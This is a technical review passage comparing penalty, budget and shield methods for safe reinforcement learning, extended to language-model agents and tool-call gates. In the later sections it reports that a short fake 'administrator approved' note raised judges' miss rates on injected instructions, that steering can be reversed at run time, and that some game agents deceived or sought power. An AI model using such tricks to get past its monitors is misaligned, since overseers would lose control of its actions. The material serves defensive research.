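A safety model can be correct during training and become wrong later. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a mine pump that must run after the water gets high but must stay off after methane appears, since running it could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action meets both requirements, and the shield has no defined response.

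A fixed shield may also block the task itself. To prevent this, the researchers include requirements that something must eventually happen, such as the high water going down. They write these in GR(1), a restricted logical language that lets a program compute a shield efficiently. Their system then works as follows:

1. A monitor compares events with the designers' assumptions and pauses the agent if one fails.
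2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether any shield can still meet all the requirements.
4. If none can, the learning program weakens the requirements too.
5. The system computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

For the pump, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The requirement that the water eventually goes down also needs the new assumption that methane-free periods long enough for pumping will keep occurring.

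The researchers trained agents while the original assumption held and tested them after it failed. An agent succeeded if it met the repaired requirements. Less negative rewards are better.

| Agent | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Deep Q-learning, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Deep Q-learning, repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
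| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 100% | 1% | −691 |

The two budget methods failed almost as completely as the fixed shield, because neither had learned what to do when high water and methane occurred together. A fixed penalty would probably have had the same problem, since a trained policy doesn't change unless learning continues.

In the video game Seaquest, a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. After training, the game was changed so that oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield failed again, while the repaired shield succeeded every time with an average reward of 58.8. Here CPO and PPO with a multiplier also succeeded every time, but with rewards of only 20.0 and 22.5. They had learned to be so cautious that the faster loss of oxygen didn't endanger them. In training, this caution had limited both to a reward of about 20,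 while the agent with the repairable shield earned 225.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired shield exists and that it has a permitted action in the agent's current state. But in their proof, the program can weaken any requirement, including one that prevents harm. In the mine, the repaired shield allows a higher risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. That may be the right choice, but the designers might want to make it themselves. The repair also starts only after the monitor detects a failed assumption, so it can't prevent harm that occurs in the same step.

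## Experiments that compare the approaches directly

Most of the experiments described so far compared methods of one kind, such as two rules for updating a multiplier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty, a budget and a shield on the same tasks, using PPO as the learning algorithm for all three.

### The LogiCity tasks

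LogiCity is a simulated city on a grid. The agent starts from a fixed cell and must reach a fixed goal. It can move left, right, up or down, or stop. Half of all episodes, chosen at random, take place at school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The agent observes only its coordinates and whether it is school time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and entering a forbidden cell ends the episode.

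| | Large map | Stochastic map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 43 × 43 | 23 × 23 |
| Pedestrians at school time | 8 | 3 |
| Area that is always forbidden | Military zone | None |
| Chance of repeating the last move | 0 | 0.3 |
| Step limit | 800 | 250 |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |

On the large map, the goal is 40 moves from the start in a direct line, but the military zone lies across that line and extends to the eastern edge. Any path around it takes at least 78 moves. On the stochastic map, an agent that tries to turn beside a pedestrian may go straight instead because of the repeated moves.

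A violation ends the episode with no reward, so the best policy on the large map is safe even without a penalty or a budget. The comparison on that map therefore mainly measures how much harm an agent causes while it learns, not how much reward it must give up to be safe.

### A shield for whole manoeuvres

The main agents in the study choose among four ready-made manoeuvres, called options, instead of single moves. Each option consists of driving in one direction to the next intersection.

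The shield starts from a short logic program that reads sensors for the four neighbouring cells and calculates the probability that a move is safe. It then changes the policy's probabilities:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

This rule removes an action only if its probability of being safe is zero, and makes other risky actions less likely. If the delivery robot picks each of its three choices equally often, the rule lowers the probability of the short route from 33% to 31% and the collision rate from 4% to 3.8%. A robot that always takes the short route would keep taking it. In LogiCity, the sensors make no errors, so the program rates each single move as certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

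To protect a whole option, the shield needs the probability that every step in it is safe. If an option has ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the option is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A neural network, called the safety critic, learns these probabilities. After each step, it moves its estimate for the option towards

P(safe | s, a) × (1 if the option has ended, otherwise the critic's estimate for the next state)

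With repeated updates, the critic's estimate at the start of a street comes to reflect the risk from a pedestrian at the end. The critic needs records of trips but not a model of how the city works. Ascari and colleagues prove that the probability the critic estimates has a single correct value if options have a maximum length. They don't prove a limit on the number of violations.

### Tuning the penalty and the budget

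Ascari and colleagues first tuned the rival methods, both of which also used options. They tried six penalties, with five runs each. Each cell gives the discounted return, then the total number of violations during training. Bold marks the chosen setting.

| Penalty per violation | Large map | Stochastic map |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 / 140 | 0.716 / 112 |
| −0.25 | 0 / 144 | 0.693 / 111 |
| −0.5 | 0 / 147 | 0.681 / 110 |
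| −0.75 | **0 / 139** | 0.704 / 104 |
| −0.9 | 0 / 147 | **0.702 / 94** |
| −1.0 | 0 / 145 | 0.679 / 99 |

For the budget, they used the Lagrangian method and tried 16 combinations of cost limit and multiplier step size, with three runs each.

| Map and cost limit | Step size 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 0 | 0.607 / 817 | 0.405 / 638 | 0.203 / 370 | 0 / 206 |
| Large, 0.05 | 0.608 / 828 | **0.602 / 773** | 0.094 / 339 | 0 / 211 |
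| Large, 0.15 | 0.609 / 864 | 0.408 / 593 | 0.101 / 329 | 0 / 270 |
| Large, 0.3 | 0.610 / 835 | 0.606 / 832 | 0.402 / 481 | 0.164 / 350 |
| Stochastic, 0 | 0.741 / 88 | 0.734 / 90 | 0.731 / 95 | 0.703 / 86 |
| Stochastic, 0.02 | 0.735 / 93 | 0.735 / 91 | **0.717 / 77** | 0.739 / 93 |
| Stochastic, 0.05 | 0.735 / 92 | 0.739 / 87 | 0.733 / 83 | 0.738 / 82 |
| Stochastic, 0.15 | 0.733 / 95 | 0.745 / 95 | 0.745 / 80 | 0.736 / 86 |

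The comparison uses the penalty setting with the fewest violations, and the budget setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. This difference in selection rules hardly matters, because none of the penalty settings solved the large map and all of them solved the stochastic one.

The large map shows how a penalty can stop an agent from learning a task it could do safely. The agent learned to reach the goal without a penalty but never did with a penalty of only 0.1, even though the best policy was still to drive there by the safe route. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal receives penalties and no rewards, so it learns to avoid risk before it learns that the trip is worthwhile. A penalty between 0 and 0.1 might have worked, but Ascari and colleagues didn't test any in that range, so their sweep has the same kind of gap as the 2017 Ant-Circle experiment.

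The multiplier caused the same problem when it rose quickly. At the largest step size, three of the four cost limits led to zero return on the large map. The settings with the fewest violations were also the ones whose agents never reached the goal. Some intermediate settings seem to have worked in only some runs. With a limit of 0 and a step size of 0.02, for example, the mean return was 0.405, which is two thirds of 0.607, as it would be if two of the three runs solved the task and one failed completely.

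On the stochastic map, the cost limit made little difference. Agents with a limit of 0 had 86 to 95 violations, and those with a limit of 0.15 had 80 to 95. Most of these violations probably happened early in training, before the agents had learned what to avoid.

### What the option shield achieved

The main experiment used ten runs per method, each lasting 500,000 steps. The table shows how many fewer violations the option shield allowed than each other method. In the online version, the critic learned at the same time as the policy, while in the pretrained version it had already learned from earlier trips.

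| Rival | Large map, online | Stochastic map, online | Stochastic map, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with no protection | 87% | – | – |
| Options with a budget | 83% | 80% | 99% |
| Options with a penalty | Rival never solved the task | 79% | 99% |
| Single moves with a one-step shield | Rival never solved the task | 75% | 98% |

The pretrained shield had almost no violations on the large map. Both versions of the shield quickly learned an optimal policy on both maps.

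The percentages also allow a rough comparison between the rival methods. On the large map, the budget agent had about a quarter fewer violations than the agent with no protection. On the stochastic map, it had at least as many violations as the penalty agent, although it had looked clearly better in the tuning runs (77 against 94). That advantage may have been luck, since 77 was the lowest of 16 averages, each over only three runs.

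On the stochastic map, the agent with the one-step shield committed only about a fifth fewer violations than the budget agent. The shield checked only the next cell, but inertia could make a collision unavoidable before the agent reached a cell next to a pedestrian. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never reached the goal. An unshielded agent that chose single moves failed too, so the shield probably wasn't the cause. Either agent would have had to make at least 78 suitable moves before receiving its first reward.

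The pretrained results may undercount violations. Ascari and colleagues count violations over the 500,000-step run and describe pretraining as a separate data-collection phase. They don't mention violations in that phase in their evaluation protocol. If the agent hit pedestrians while collecting the data, the true total is higher than the reported one, possibly much higher. The online figures of 83% and 80% are therefore the better measure of how far the shield reduces violations when training takes place in the real world.

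Online learning also slowed training. On a laptop, 100,000 steps on the large map took 156 seconds with the online shield and 115 with the budget. On the stochastic map, they took 193 and 112 seconds respectively.

### A shield with a complete safety model

The option shield learns about danger from experience. In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead tested a case where the designers know all the probabilities that affect safety. They compared their risk-allowance shield with CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and PPO with no protection.

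| Task | States | Longest episode | Limit on probability of harm | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 1 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing 1 and 2 | 400 each | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 each |
| Pacman | Over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast setting more than 20 times. In the colour-bomb and bridge tasks, it crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding bombs or lava, and a random move sometimes replaces the one it chose. In Pacman, it collects coins while a ghost moves around the maze. Even without the coins, which affect only the reward, the shield's calculations cover more than 100,000 states.

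The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on every task. It earned close to the maximum return in the colour-bomb and bridge tasks. It learned slightly more slowly than unprotected PPO on most tasks, and much more slowly on the bridge tasks, where PPO could go straight across the lava. The two budget methods seemed to learn the constraint correctly, but neither optimised the reward on every task, and the shielded agent clearly outperformed both.

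The experiment's settings explain part of this result. The budget methods updated their policies once every 2,048 steps, so 25,000 steps allowed only about 12 updates. In the bridge tasks, a batch of that size may hold only three complete episodes. The measured risk is then zero if none of them ends in the lava, and one in three if one does, which is more than 30 times the limit of 0.01. Neither measurement provides much useful information for adjusting a multiplier.

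Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a much looser limit of 0.5, larger batches and three runs per method. CPO now found the best policy on the first colour-bomb grid and in media streaming while staying roughly within the limit, but it needed far more steps than the shielded agent. PPO with a multiplier still failed on both. On the other tasks they reran, neither budget method converged within a million steps. The strict limits were not the only problem, then, and the researchers suspect the multiplier adapted too slowly.

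Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in a grid where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and a fixed penalty of −1 for slipping into lava. With only this penalty, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. With shields that limited the risk to 0.01 or 0.001, it reached a high reward early and had only a few violations.

### A shield that learns from images

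An earlier study, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), compared shielded agents with a competing method without giving either a safety model. The agents steered simulated robots through three Safety Gym tasks using only camera images. Both methods used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict how the environment will change and then trains the agent on those predictions.

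Before each action, the shield uses this network to simulate many possible futures. If too many contain a violation, a backup policy takes over. The backup policy is also learned, by training a second agent to minimise cost.

The researchers prove that the estimated risk is accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the shield simulates at least (2/ε²)·ln(2/δ) futures. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, it needs 738 futures. The proof also assumes that the network's predictions are very close to the truth in every state, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

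At first, the shield and the policy fought for control. The policy repeatedly tried to drive through a hazard, the shield repeatedly braked, and returns varied widely. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore added penalties to the policy's training. This works because the policy practises in imagined situations without the shield, so its own mistakes still have a cost there. They tried three versions:

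- **Simple penalty:** subtract a multiple of the expected future cost from the return.
- **Probabilistic penalty:** also give less weight to the reward from actions that are likely to be unsafe.
- **Counterexample penalty:** also give less weight to the reward from imagined futures that contain a violation.

The comparison method was an augmented Lagrangian without a shield. This budget method adjusts the weight on cost during training. The table lists the final return, then the total violations during training, averaged over five runs.

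| Task and training frames | Shield, simple | Shield, probabilistic | Shield, counterexample | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million | 17.3 / 9,354 | 17.8 / 13,937 | 18.2 / 10,766 | 19.2 / 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | 10.6 / 29,720 | 10.3 / 30,673 | 9.2 / 30,839 | 15.8 / 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | 8.9 / 11,423 | 5.9 / 13,236 | 6.0 / 14,500 | 11.2 / 28,639 |

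The shields, which were built from learned parts, cut violations by 41% to 63%, but even the best shielded agent still had over 9,000. They also lowered the return by 5% to 10% on PointGoal1 and by about a third or more on PointGoal2.

More training narrowed the gap in return. After 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the return was 19.5 with the probabilistic penalty, 18.7 with the counterexample penalty and 19.7 with the augmented Lagrangian. The return with the simple penalty fell to 16.6, and the researchers report that this version appeared to become unstable in long runs.

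### Comparisons that a shield lost

In other recent experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PROSH, the shield with a learned estimate of future cost, with PPO-Sauté, a budget method that tracks the remaining budget in the state. Both were safe on the Hopper running task, where PPO-Sauté earned the highest reward of all the methods tested. On the two circling tasks, PPO-Sauté was also safe but earned less than PROSH.

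A shield helps least when an agent can easily learn the safe route by itself. On the simplest of four obstacle courses, Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield of 2026 had a return of 32.2, slightly below the 32.9 of PPO with a multiplier, which is a cost-budget method. Both were safe on that course. On the harder courses, PPO with a multiplier hit obstacles in most or all episodes.

In other tasks, the better choice depends on how much harm a violation does. In a cart-and-pole task where the cart had to move at a set speed, CPO earned a reward of 152 and stayed safe with probability 0.98, while the recovery-based shield was always safe but earned only 31. CPO is the better choice if a fall only means resetting a simulator, but a 2% chance of a fall may be too high if it would destroy the machine.

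### Unequal knowledge

Kushwaha and colleagues point out that shields often rely on a model of the environment, a predefined set of safe states or an outside supervisor. The methods compared with shields in these experiments had none of these. In the 2025 study, for example, the CPO agent could learn about a bomb only by touching it. In LogiCity, the shield receives readings from neighbouring cells and rules for interpreting them, while the penalty and budget agents receive only coordinates, the time of day and a signal after each violation.

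These experiments show that accurate safety knowledge prevents a lot of harm, but they don't show that a shield is the best way to use it. Designers with a complete model could also use it to help a budget agent. If they know the reward too, they can compute the best budget policy exactly by linear programming, without any training. The first colour-bomb grid has 81 states, so the linear program would have only 81 × 4 = 324 unknowns. That is small enough to solve, although Hamel-De le Court and colleagues argue that linear programming doesn't scale well.

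Designers could use the model to build a simulator even without knowing the reward. A penalty or budget agent could learn to avoid bombs there, where touching one does no damage, before it learned the real task. Comparing a shielded agent with this one would separate the benefit of having the model from the benefit of blocking actions.

The 2024 study comes closest to giving shielded and unshielded agents the same information, because both learned from the same kind of images and cost signals. Its shields cut violations by roughly half, compared with 80% or more in LogiCity. This suggests that a shield's advantage is smaller when it has to learn what is dangerous, although differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

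### Different definitions of success

The methods also have different targets. The LogiCity shield is meant to make every option safe, while the budget agent is allowed some violations in return for reward. In its tuning runs on the stochastic map, the chosen budget agent had a cost limit of 0.02 and a return of 0.717, which corresponds to trips of about 34 steps. At that length, 500,000 steps would contain about 14,700 episodes. If the limit applies to each episode, it permits about 290 violations, and the agent had 77. The agent therefore probably stayed well within its limit, although it ranks as much less safe than the shield in the comparison.

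On the large map, the budget agent did exceed its violation limit. Its return corresponds to trips of about 102 steps, so a run had about 4,900 episodes. A limit of 0.05 violations per episode would allow about 245 violations, but the agent had 773.

The 2025 study has a related mismatch, because its shield limits the probability of harm while the methods it is compared with limit the expected cost. If an agent can hit more than one bomb in an episode, the same numerical limit is stricter for those methods.

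Counting all violations during training also favours shields, because they act from the first episode. This is the right measure for a robot that learns in a real warehouse, but if a robot trains in an accurate simulator before deployment, its designers care about the finished policy. On the stochastic map, every method ended with an optimal or nearly optimal return, so the large differences in total violations aren't evidence that the finished policies differed as much.

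### Small tasks and uneven tuning

Most of these environments are tiny. The large LogiCity map has only 3,698 combinations of position and school time, with the same start and goal in every episode. That is few enough that Ascari and colleagues could also store the safety estimates in an ordinary table. They name more realistic driving simulators as the next step.

Results from a larger machine suggest that the difficulty grows quickly. Goodall and Belardinelli tried their recovery-based shield on a simulated hopping robot whose state consists of 11 numbers. The shield intervened at every step. The robot never fell and earned 1,000, exactly the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, so it gained nothing from hopping forwards. This ties for the best return of any perfectly safe agent in their table. They conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup controller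 and the size of the region where it is known to work.

Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Ascari and colleagues did better than most by trying 22 settings for the penalty and the budget on each map, but they also chose a different network size, learning rate and number of updates for their own safety critic on each map. In their 2025 study, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gave the budget methods settings comparable to those of the shielded agent, and they describe no search for better ones in the main experiment. Such choices may help explain why two research groups got such different returns from the same budget method on HalfCheetah.

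## Penalties, budgets and shields for language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model works as an agent, its action may be a whole reply or a tool call, which is text that makes another program do something, such as book a flight. If the model can choose from 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens. A shield can't store a risk for each sequence the way it could for each move on a grid.

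Harm is also harder to detect. A sensor can register a collision, but whether an email is deceptive depends on its meaning and on what came before it. Designers therefore rely on a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples) or on written rules, such as a company's travel policy. Nobody has a complete model of how customers, websites and mail servers will respond. Penalties, budgets and shields still work in principle, but each now depends on an error-prone way of detecting harm.

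### Penalising and banning actions in text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) compared a penalty with something close to a shield. They went through more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games and labelled the immoral actions, rating their severity from 1 to 3. The games' rewards were a poor guide to morality, since 17.2% of the actions that earned reward in expert playthroughs were immoral by these labels.

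In their agent, the language model GPT-2 proposed a list of actions, and Q-learning estimated the value of each. The penalty version subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each action judged immoral. The other version left the reward unchanged and subtracted 10 from the action's estimated value, which in practice banned it unless every action on the list was immoral. A classifier judged each action from its text, without the surrounding story. The researchers then repeated both versions with the true labels in place of the classifier.

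| Method | Judge | Harm per episode (summed severity) | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty | True labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban | True labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With true labels, the ban left about a tenth as much harm as the penalty. With the classifier, which scored only 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions, the ban was only slightly better. The article's text says it cut harm by 64%, but the figures in its tables give 39%.

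The researchers tried only one size of penalty, and no agent got far into the games. An expert who finishes a game accumulates a harm score of 14.12, so a more capable agent might have done more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that penalties have an advantage over bans, because a penalty can be based on an action's consequences, while a ban has to be decided before the action is taken.

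### Steering an agent after training

Pan and colleagues released a larger set of games, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It has 134 text games in which the agent picks from a list of choices, with labels for harms such as deception, killing and seeking power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents to score points in ten of the games and then changed their choices without retraining them:

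π(a) = (1 − α)·P_agent(a) + α·P_classifier(a)

The classifier's distribution favours actions that seem unlikely to involve a chosen kind of harm, and α sets its influence. This is weaker than a shield because, at α = 0.5, an action the agent was certain to take keeps a probability of at least 0.5, however harmful it is.

The table compares these agents with an earlier design by Pan and colleagues, which subtracts a harm penalty from the estimated values of actions during training. Points are shown as a percentage of the total available, and the other columns are scaled so that random play scores 100.

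| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Harm penalty in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces more ethical behaviour than the earlier method. But the difference in total violations is small, and steering at α = 0.5 reduced points by almost half, compared with 7% for the harm penalty. Steering looks better when judged on a single kind of harm, because each agent was steered away from only one kind at a time. Agents steered away from killing at α = 1 killed half as often as random players, while agents with the harm penalty killed about as often as random players.

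Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. The researchers also ran the method in reverse on agents trained with the harm penalty. Without any retraining, killing and deception rose close to the levels of agents trained only for points. Anyone who controls α at run time can therefore undo much of the effect of that training.

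### Budgets in training from human feedback

Chatbot developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, separates the two. People compare replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c. For a prompt x and a reply y, the training problem is

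maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and a reference model, and β controls how strongly training keeps the two similar. The algorithm is the Lagrangian method with PPO.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training lowered the cost scores of replies by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. But the same cost model guided the training and measured the results, so the test couldn't reveal harm that the cost model fails to detect.

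A learned cost also makes the budget harder to interpret. Comparisons show which of two replies is worse but not where harm begins. Adding 3 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged but could put every reply over budget. The training data therefore also record whether each reply is safe, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes. A fixed penalty doesn't need these safety labels, because adding 3 to every cost lowers every penalised reward by the same amount. The scale of the costs still matters, since doubling every cost doubles the penalty.

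The budget also applies to the average cost across prompts. Suppose each harmful reply has a cost of 1, every other reply has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.05. If 5% of prompts ask for help with fraud, a model that helps with all of them and behaves well otherwise is within budget.

### When a fixed penalty could be enough

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty in place of the adjusted multiplier. For the delivery robot, a fixed weight failed because the two routes tied at the weight that the budget required. The KL term in RLHF removes such ties, much as the entropy term does in the method of Müller and colleagues. For a fixed weight λ, the best policy is

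π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model.

Suppose the robot trains with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each of its three options equally often. With a weight of about 56, it then takes the short route in 38% of episodes, for an expected cost of 0.05. So in theory, a fixed penalty can reproduce the budget exactly.

Designers still have to find the right weight, and a small β makes this difficult. At β = 0.1, raising the weight from 47 to 53 reduces how often the robot takes the short route from 92% to 8%. The right weight also changes with the mix of prompts. A multiplier finds it automatically, but only for the prompts used in training.

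*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. If 40 of 1,000 test replies are harmful, the observed rate is 4%, but Hoeffding's inequality only shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 7.9%. Confirming that the true rate is below 5% would take about 15,000 replies at the same observed rate. The 2025 method therefore replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee.

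*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates text, without retraining it. The method acts at the same point as a shield, but it trades harm against reward instead of forbidding harm.

### Checking tool calls against a procedure

Tool calls are easier to shield than ordinary text because they have names and arguments that a program can check. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) compute a shield from a written manual. In their example, an agent that books business travel must check the distance before any booking and must not book flights under 500 km. It may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

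They build the shield once for each manual:

1. One language model translates the manual into logical formulas about the order of calls and the values of their arguments.
2. A second model writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements between the formulas and the tests.
3. A program converts the formulas about order into a game between the agent and its environment, much as for an absolute shield. At each point in the game, it marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress.

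While the agent works, another language model converts the user's request and any free-text results into labels the shield can use. The shield then checks each proposed call in one of two ways.

The text version works like a post-shield. If a call breaks a rule, the shield blocks it and returns a message with the rule and a permitted call, but the agent decides what to do next. The token version also acts earlier, like a pre-shield. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to forbidden tool names, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to useful calls. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. The shield restricts each argument separately, which can let a forbidden combination through, so it also checks the finished call.

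The next table shows results on AgentOrca, a set of banking and healthcare tasks. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed correctly, following the procedure, in all five attempts.

| Agent | Banking: no shield | Text | Token | Healthcare: no shield | Text | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
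| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |

The shield helped the weaker agents most. On MANTRA, another set of tasks, Llama often did not follow the text version's advice. The token version worked better, raising Llama's score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

Anand and colleagues also tested other tools that block calls, and the results show why a shield needs to suggest an alternative. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five runs the agent then booked no flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly required the user's confirmation. On MANTRA's Operations tasks, DynaGuard reduced Qwen3's single-attempt success rate from 62% to 34%, while MENTOR's text version raised it to 80%. With Qwen3.6, however, AgentSpec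 reached 84% on the same tasks and MENTOR 79%.

These scores combine following the rules with finishing the task. Anand and colleagues counted one kind of violation separately, in a test where agents registered hospital patients. The test's automatic scorer didn't check the details that agents entered. Without a shield, 68% of the Qwen3 runs and 48% of the Llama runs that it marked as successful used details that didn't match the patient's records. With the text version of the shield, none did.

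The shield depends on a correct translation of the manual. When Claude Sonnet wrote the formulas instead of Claude Opus 5, the share of Operations tasks that Qwen3 completed in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%. Wrong labels can make an agent perform worse than it would without a shield. With Llama 3.1 as the labelling model, Gemma 4 completed 5% of one group of tasks in all three attempts. Without a shield, it had completed at least 23% of them in all five attempts.

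### Which rules a shield can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced even with a perfect judge. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each tool call before it takes effect. To enforce a rule, the gate must prevent every violation without ever interfering with an agent that obeys the rule. Ray proves that this is possible only if each violation of the rule happens at a definite moment and the gate has enough memory to recognise that moment.

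A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, because it can keep a running total for each one. It can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. But no gate can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

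Designers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. MENTOR can't force an agent to book a trip, but it can refuse to let the agent finish without a booking. The agent may still waste its remaining calls, and on MANTRA the shield stopped refusing after 25 calls.

### Judges that make mistakes

Other rules depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal data to strangers. A judge that blocks more calls misses fewer violations but also stops more harmless calls. Ray shows that, given the information available to the judge, no combination of filters can improve this trade-off beyond a certain limit.

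The risk of a miss also adds up over an episode, so Ray's basic guarantee for a whole episode divides the permitted risk by the number of steps, as the cautious probabilistic shields described earlier do.

The guarantee can be too strict to be useful. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones of the kind that attackers hide in web pages or emails. Every judge had to block everything to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on a single decision, because each calibration set contained only 17 or 18 malicious instructions and this kind of guarantee needs at least 19. A judge based on Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions when the limit was raised to 10%.

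The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. Attackers can break this assumption. Adding a 16-token note that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray then ran a language-model agent 949 times under each of three conditions: no gate, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

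| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one hardly affected the agent's work, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a second test on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Designers therefore can't use recordings of an agent that ran without a gate to predict how well one will work.

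Designers rarely have a finite model of how a real agent reacts to being blocked. If they did, they could choose the best gate by minimising the cost of blocking harmless calls while keeping the probability of an unsafe episode within a limit. Ray shows that linear programming can solve this budget problem, and that the best solution chooses at random between at most two gates at the start of each episode. The delivery robot mixes its two routes for the same reason.

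### Using a shield's checks as a reward

Some industrial systems do have an accurate simulator. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to shield a language model that controls a simulated power grid. Some of the grid's lines are overloaded at the start, and the agent needs several actions to fix them. The shield tries each action on a copy of the grid before the agent takes it.

A shield that allowed only actions that ended every overload blocked every first step, so it recovered the grid in none of 120 episodes. A shield that allowed the total overload to rise by at most 5% per action recovered it in 96. The shield in SiLR checks each line separately and blocks any action that overloads a new line or makes an existing overload more than slightly worse. It recovered the grid in all 120.

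A total, like an average cost, can hide serious damage. If the overloads on two lines change from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line is in much greater danger.

Zhou and colleagues also used the shield's checks as a reward. They trained Qwen3-8B behind the shield on nine difficult scenarios and then tested it without the shield. The untrained model recovered the grid in 77.8% of these tests. Training with a reward that measured the change in each overload raised this to 84.4%. Simpler rewards lowered it, to 73.3% with a reward based on the shield's verdicts and 66.7% with one based on the number of overloads. Training behind a shield had again made the agent dependent on it, unless the reward also distinguished better safe actions from worse ones. On 15 new scenarios without the shield, the model trained with the detailed reward succeeded in 14 and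 the untrained model in 9.
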